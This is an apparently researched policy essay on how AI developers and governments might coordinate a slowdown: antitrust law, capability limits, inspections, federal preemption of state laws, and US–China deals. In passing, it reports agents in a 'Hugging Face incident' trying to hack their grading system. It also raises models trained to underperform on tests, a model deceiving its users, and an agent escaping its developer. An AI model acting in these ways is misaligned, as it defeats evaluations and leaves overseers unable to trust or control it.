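ABC, CBS and NBC took two of the three years to publish joint standards. In 1993 they also agreed to put warnings on some violent programmes. Congress was evidently not satisfied, because in 1996 it required most new televisions to include a chip that let parents block violent programmes.

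Amodei's request for a waiver covering safety conversations resembles this Act. The Act's expiry date and single purpose would be worth copying, since they limit what companies can do under the exemption. But the Act protected only voluntary guidelines, and a network that ignored them could keep any viewers it gained. AI developers would have much more to gain by ignoring a guideline on how fast to develop AI. A waiver that let them discuss a pause, but not inspect one another or penalise those who broke it, would do little to slow the race.

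### Legal routes to an agreement

Developers have several other options, which offer different degrees of protection:

| Route | Who decides | What it offers | Main limit for a joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guidelines** | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department | A general account of what they consider lawful | Do not bind courts, customers or states |
| **Business review letter** | Justice Department | Its view of one specific plan | Does not stop private lawsuits |
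| **Standards body** | Courts, under existing law | The rule of reason, and reduced damages if the body notifies the agencies | Reduced damages do not extend to member companies |
| **Defense Production Act** | The president and attorney general | A defence against antitrust suits for an approved agreement | Must serve national defence |
| **Narrow exemption** | Congress | Immunity for whatever the statute lists | May cover only talks or information |
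| **Statutory mandate** | Congress | A legal duty to slow down, with no agreement needed | Congress must pass it |

The FTC and Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, without replacing them. The two agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, which CEI welcomes in its *Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. CEI and the Mercatus Center, which both favour free markets, want the new guidelines to cover cooperation on AI safety. Felstead would like them to specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

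The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz takes a narrower position in its *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026). It supports protecting joint evaluations and the sharing of information about misuse, but says that sharing plans for future output and innovation should remain "highly suspect". The firm invests in start-ups that compete with the leading developers, so it has a commercial reason to oppose coordination among those developers. The distinction is still useful, because two companies can compare ways to detect a model that deceives its users without telling each other when their next models will launch.

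Business review letters would let officials check a plan before companies act on it. ProMarket suggests using them for a coalition that companies formed to defend against AI-assisted hacking, and warns that the coalition must not become a front for an illegal cartel. A letter suits a specific testing programme better than a pause whose length and scope might change each month.

Lawyers disagree about how much new law developers need. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He is probably right about shared tests and warnings, but it is much less clear that he is right about a promise to hold back products.

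Congress could exempt some cooperation among AI developers from antitrust law. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill to protect AI developers that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Felstead's March article in Lawfare suggests that an exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks could serve as a model. That kind of protection would let one developer warn another that criminals had found a way around its safeguards, but it wouldn't let the two agree to stop training models.

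Felstead considers a mandate the cleanest solution. If a statute requires every frontier developer to stop at a certain danger threshold, a company that obeys is not conspiring with anyone. The legally safest way to coordinate a slowdown is therefore through legislation, such as the bills in Congress that would impose limits, rather than an agreement among developers.

### The White House accord

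President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". But on 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

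The accord may encourage better checks inside each company, but it does not protect an agreement on pace from antitrust suits. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this informal approval gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant immunity. If developers agreed to slow down with a president's encouragement, the next president's Justice Department could still sue them.

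### Would a slowdown protect the public or the leaders?

Critics suspect that the companies want an exemption for their own benefit. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to the industry regulating itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down.

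A slowdown could raise developers' profits even if it did nothing for safety. Suppose each company spends $10 billion on every new generation of models and releases one a year. If they all agree to release one every 18 months, each saves about $3.3 billion a year, and customers wait six months longer for each improvement. No company loses ground to the others. The leader benefits most, because its rivals have fewer chances to overtake it.

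The proposal may still be sincere. In the example of a race that traps companies, they also earn more when everyone takes care, and the public benefits too. Whether the public benefits from an agreement to slow down depends on what developers do with the extra time. Amodei wants them to use it to make models safer, and wants evaluators to confirm that they have. An agreement that let companies keep the whole $3.3 billion without requiring more safety work would look much more like a cartel.

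A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general has taken a similar view, urging Congress to pass rules on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition (Chen, 2026, *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*). State attorneys general can bring antitrust cases themselves, so a developer that relied on favorable federal guidelines might still have to defend a pause against state lawsuits.

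### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

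Developers can't agree on such a limit without a way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. If a model always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute while they are still training a model, so a limit could apply long before release.

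Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. For example, a developer might adjust a finished model so that it predicts ordinary text badly but writes code as well as before.

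Kaplan also warned that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its guesses about the next word, so a company near the perplexity limit would have a reason to spend more on it. This might produce a more dangerous model with the same score, since training on rewards can also teach a model to cheat. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Amodei, the agents tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

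Developers could instead agree to limit how well their models score on several tests of real tasks. But models soon master such tests, so someone would have to keep replacing them, and each company would want tests that suited its own models. A developer could also train a model to deliberately do badly on the tests.

Any numerical limit agreed among rivals raises the antitrust problem again. If four companies promise not to sell a model that scores above a certain level, they have agreed to cap the quality of their products. Publishing Anthropic's figures, as Kaplan did, is less risky than exchanging them privately, because customers and regulators can see them too. But publishing a measurement only prepares for an agreement. To put a limit into force without antitrust risk, the companies would probably need Congress to set it or to exempt them.

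### Catching a cheat

Even a legal agreement will fail if developers can break it without anyone noticing. In the two-firm example, a firm that cheats gains 2 at once and loses 3 at every release after its rival finds out. If a firm values each release 80% as much as the one before, a one-in-six chance that inspectors will catch it at each release is enough to deter it from cheating. If it values each release only half as much as the one before, that chance has to be two in three.

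AI that helps build its own successor makes an agreement harder to keep, because a developer that expects the next model to decide the race cares little about later releases. Inspectors would have to catch cheating early enough to stop the model, rather than just report it afterwards.

Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to do this. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would have access similar to an employee's and could examine training as it happens, so they would be more likely to discover an undeclared training run than someone who only tests models at release. They could also ask staff why a supposed safety experiment needed so many chips.

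During a pause in large training runs, researchers could keep looking for more efficient methods. This work may need little computing power, so it is harder to detect than a large training run. When the pause ended, developers could immediately use what they had learned and make up much of the lost time. If the agreement also covered research, evaluators would have to judge whether a new idea was for safety or capability, and many ideas serve both.

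The Anthropic Institute acknowledges that developers would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. It says no organisation yet has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. If the developers decide, a company can call for a pause to catch up with its rivals or to keep its lead. An independent body would be better able to resist such calls, but it would need access to every serious developer, including those in China.

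## Competition between governments over AI rules

A national law can stop developers from undercutting one another at home, but it may not last if other governments offer looser rules. The EU has delayed part of its AI Act, partly because companies said it put them at a disadvantage. In the United States, the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, and supporters of that effort say American developers must stay ahead of China's. Strict rules can also spread abroad when the market they govern is too large for developers to leave.

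### When developers can leave

Suppose two countries host five AI developers each, and each developer is worth 1 unit to its host. A developer under lax rules also does 0.3 units of harm to each country, wherever it is based, while one under strict rules does none. If both countries are strict, each gets 5 units. If both are lax, each gets 2, because the ten developers together do 3 units of harm to each country.

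If only one country is strict, the result depends on how many of its developers move to the other:

| Developers that move | Strict country gets | Lax country gets | What each government prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.2 | Strict rules, whatever the other does |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4.9 | The same rules as the other |
| 3 | −0.4 | 5.6 | Lax rules, whatever the other does |

Governments race to the bottom in the last row, where both end up with 2 although both could have had 5. There is no race in the first row, and a government that loosens its rules to keep developers makes a mistake.

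Politicians have to guess how easily developers would leave over a new rule, and developers have a reason to exaggerate. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI still sells ChatGPT there.

Moving abroad also achieves little if a law covers every model sold in a country, wherever the developer is based. The AI Act covers models on the European market even if their developers are in California, so a developer can escape it only by giving up European customers. Rules on training and internal use are easier to escape, because a developer can train and use a model elsewhere and never offer it in the country that has the rules. Those rules matter most for dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face breach.

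### When a strict rule spreads

Strict rules can also spread from one government to another, the opposite of a race to the bottom. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company that must follow a strict European rule may follow it everywhere, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Other governments may then copy the rule, since their own companies already comply.

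Suppose a developer earns 100 worldwide, 25 of it in a strict market. Following the strict rule everywhere would cost 10. Following it only in the strict market would cost 3, plus 12 to maintain a second version of the model. Leaving the market would cost 25. The developer would therefore follow the rule everywhere, since that costs least. If maintaining a second version cost only 2, the developer would sell a safer product in the strict market and the old one elsewhere. If the developer earned only 4 in the strict market, it would leave that market.

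A government's rule spreads to other places when its market is large and developers can't easily make a separate version of the product for it. A rule about how developers train or secure a model is likely to spread, because they train each model once and store the same weights for all their customers. A rule about release dates or features is easier to confine to one place. For example, Apple delayed its Siri AI in the EU, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

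Legislators also copy one another directly. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft Great American AI Act took some of its disclosure rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. But copying can weaken a rule, as it did when New York gave up its ban on dangerous releases and adopted most of California's weaker text.

### Europe's delay

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them in its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states settled on new dates in May 2026:

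- **Stand-alone high-risk systems:** 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.
- **AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices:** 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late and some member states had not yet chosen regulators. It also wanted to cut costs for European companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report for the Commission on Europe's competitiveness, also called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

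Late standards are a good reason for some delay, since companies can't easily meet unfinished requirements. The Commission first proposed to start the rules soon after the standards were ready, or on the later dates at the latest. Fixed dates give companies the whole delay even if the standards are ready early, which is harder to explain by late standards alone.

Europe has postponed many of its rules for companies that adapt AI models but kept those for the models' original developers, so the delay is not a general retreat on frontier AI. Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules for companies that adapt models can backfire, but the high-risk rules may be strict enough to avoid that problem.

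### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

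The Senate tried to soften the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed to a five-year version, then turned against it because it could have blocked laws that protect children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The House bill included no federal safety rules to replace the blocked state laws, so it would have left developers with fewer limits and nothing new to stop them from undercutting one another on safety.

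That November, House Republicans considered reviving the idea in the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Members of Congress who opposed the plan wrote to the leaders of both chambers (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Congress left the plan out of the bill. President Trump had meanwhile demanded "one Federal Standard" to replace a patchwork of 50 state regimes, as *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports.

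Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC has argued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out what followed:

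1. On 20 March the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
2. On 14 May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which xAI and the Justice Department had challenged in court, with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the change removed important safety and testing requirements.
3. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's old Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

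Colorado changed its law before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not be the main reason, since legislators had already amended the Act once, but the threat of a long case can make a state back down even if it would have won. The administration has also put direct pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

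Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, reported in June that state legislators from both parties were going ahead with regulation despite the pressure. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois lawmakers had already passed their frontier AI bill by then.

### How much the 2026 bills would override

The federal bills of 2026 combine preemption of state laws with concessions to developers' critics, and they differ mainly in how many state laws they would override.

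| Proposal | State laws it would override | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Moratorium, 2025** | Most laws specific to AI, for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| **Great American AI Act draft, June** | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Never introduced |
| **FRONTIER Act, July** | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Before the House |
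| **Senate negotiators' bill, September** | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | No published text |
| **Trahan's revision, November** | Laws weaker than the federal one | Proposed for the FRONTIER Act |

The June draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). Bullock thinks courts would have read this broadly. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk, because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same logic, a law about selling chatbots would count as a law on development if developers could obey it only by changing how they train the chatbots. Bullock says the laws at risk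 include a Texas ban on building AI to produce child sexual abuse material and perhaps several states' child safety rules for chatbots.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Its sponsors meant it to target the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws such as those on negligence. But the Act's preemption clause bars only "new substantive obligations", and a court might decide that a law already in force isn't new, which could let California keep SB 53 but prevent it from strengthening the law.

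In November Trahan proposed what she calls "floor preemption", in which the federal law would replace weaker state laws but states could still go further. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That could be hard to decide when two laws differ in kind, such as when one requires quicker incident reports and the other requires better audits.

### One rule or fifty

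The usual argument for a national rule is that developers shouldn't have to follow 50 different ones. This argument is fairly weak for frontier developers today, since the three state laws are so similar. It could become stronger if more states pass laws and those laws conflict. For example, one state might require a developer to publish a test that another requires it to keep secret.

Bullock argues more convincingly that states lack the staff and powers to regulate AI well. Illinois will require audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, so auditors may compete to be the most lenient. California can't demand much more than the minimal safety framework that xAI has published. A federal agency could set a minimum standard for frameworks and revoke the licences of lenient auditors. It could also handle secret intelligence about weapons, which a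 state insurance or emergency office is poorly placed to do.

The case for keeping state laws rests largely on Congress's record. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) says the federal government has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. States have passed three frontier AI laws, while Congress has passed none. Bullock therefore considered the June draft harmful on balance, although he called its safety rules the best federal proposal so far. The draft would have blocked whatever laws states might have passed from 2027 through 2029, when AI will probably be more dangerous and voters more worried.

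A national rule can also lower standards if it sets a ceiling that states can't exceed. Suppose California would require 90 days of testing, most states would require none, and Congress would require 30. Developers train one model for the whole country, so without preemption they would probably all test for 90 days. With a 30-day ceiling, they would test for 30, even though most states' formal requirements had risen. Under Trahan's floor, they would still test for 90.

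The remaining fair objection to a federal floor is that California's legislature would be setting the standard for Texans, who can't vote for it. But Texas would suffer too if a developer in San Francisco lost control of a model, and Congress can answer the objection by raising the federal standard to California's level. The narrow exchange Bullock favours, in which each federal rule replaces only state rules on the same subject, would make more sense if Congress had to update its rules every few years.

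### The China objection

In the two-firm example, a careful firm earned 1 if its rival rushed, and the rival earned 8. A national safety law could put every American developer in the careful firm's position if Chinese developers didn't have to follow it. Senator Ted Cruz made this argument in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". OpenAI and Google made similar points that year, and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

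If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones could overtake them, which is a serious concern even for someone who cares only about safety. The world would then still face the same dangerous models a little later, and the United States would have less power to influence them. China's government could also use a large lead for surveillance or war.

In 2023, Dario Amodei told the Senate that stopping American AI development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argued that if the United States denied China advanced chips, democracies would have time to build AI more carefully under common laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with him about chips, complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had still committed himself to racing because others would go ahead regardless. According to Cheng (2026), in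 *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, even Amodei's September plan for a slowdown called for work with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

A longer lead leaves more room for caution. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and a law makes them wait three months before using each new model to build the next. If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, the lead lasts through two waits but not three. If half of China's progress comes from copying American models, each wait shortens the lead by only a month and a half, because Chinese developers have less to copy, and the lead lasts through five waits.

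The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI is uncertain. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind, much closer than that lead would suggest. One reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

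China also regulates AI. Since 2023, developers have had to register public chatbots, pass a security assessment and make their products reflect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. In some ways this is stricter than American law, since a chatbot can't legally launch to the public in China without official clearance. But the binding rules mostly cover what AI says, and much less whether it could escape control or help build a weapon. Abiri notes that officials dropped a broader licensing requirement from the 2023 rules, and other scholars think they did so to help Chinese firms compete.

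### Does dropping rules buy security?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow development enough to matter, and winning adds more security than the rushed models take away.

He has the most evidence against the first. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly 12 times as much private investment. Ideas still spread through published research, open models, theft and people changing jobs. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model using less powerful chips that Nvidia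 had designed to comply with American export rules.

But someone who fears China could reply that a lead of a few months is small enough that slow regulation would erase it. Abiri's figures also come from before AI did much of the work of building its successors. AI's help probably explains most of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. If the speed-up continues, a lead of a few months could become a much larger advantage, but there would also be less time to notice that a model was unsafe.

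Whether the second condition holds varies greatly from rule to rule. Publishing a safety framework takes a few employees and delays nothing. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, which could lengthen a five-month training run to six months if the company had no spare chips. Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay each generation of models by 60 to 90 days. The China objection is therefore weak against disclosure laws and most liability rules, but strong against a long pause by one country.

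Abiri's third point is the most persuasive. A model that can help terrorists make a virus threatens Americans whoever built it, and an AI agent that escapes its developer in California won't be confined to the United States. Some safety rules also protect America's lead over China. If a developer spends a year building a model and China steals the weights, China gets the same model without doing the work. A law that required better security would slow American developers slightly and could slow Chinese ones much more.

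### Chips in exchange for limits

Countries could end a race between them by signing an agreement, but so far governments have signed little that binds them. China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, but according to Abiri, its only firm commitment was to meet again.

Amodei's proposed deal with China would ban uses such as designing biological weapons, require tests before release, and limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI. It would also let the two countries pause together if the danger became too great. At the same time, he wants tighter controls on chip exports, action against distillation, and better security at American developers.

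LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a conflict between stopping the AI race and keeping China short of chips. Suppose China expects a payoff of 3 from an open race. A deal that stops the race but keeps China short of chips might give the United States 8 and China 2, so China would refuse it. China's best chance of catching up with few chips is to find more efficient methods, and a limit on using AI for research would take that chance away. China might even attack chip factories in Taiwan if it thought the United States was about to gain permanent military superiority.

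LawAI therefore proposes that the United States keep its export controls until China agrees to limits, then give China equal access to chips. In the example, both countries would get 6. The proposal is modeled on nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal forces because neither would agree to be dominated.

To sign an equal deal, American leaders would have to accept that China might catch up. If they expect to win an open race and value that at 7, they will refuse an equal deal worth 6, just as firms that profit from racing refuse a truce. They would probably sign only if they believed that winning the race could also be a disaster.

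The deal also depends on the United States keeping something to trade. Export controls work only if the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, enforce them too, and each loses sales by doing so. Chinese companies have stockpiled chips and rented computing power abroad. The United States also gave up some of its leverage in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, with no safety conditions. Because chips are hard to take back after delivery, the United States would need to send them in stages, with each shipment depending on inspection results.

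Those inspections would be harder than the checks used in early nuclear agreements. The first American–Soviet limits on missiles, in 1972, relied mainly on satellites, and the two countries did not agree to regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. From the first day of an AI agreement, inspectors would need access to the data centres in both countries and to records of what the chips had done.
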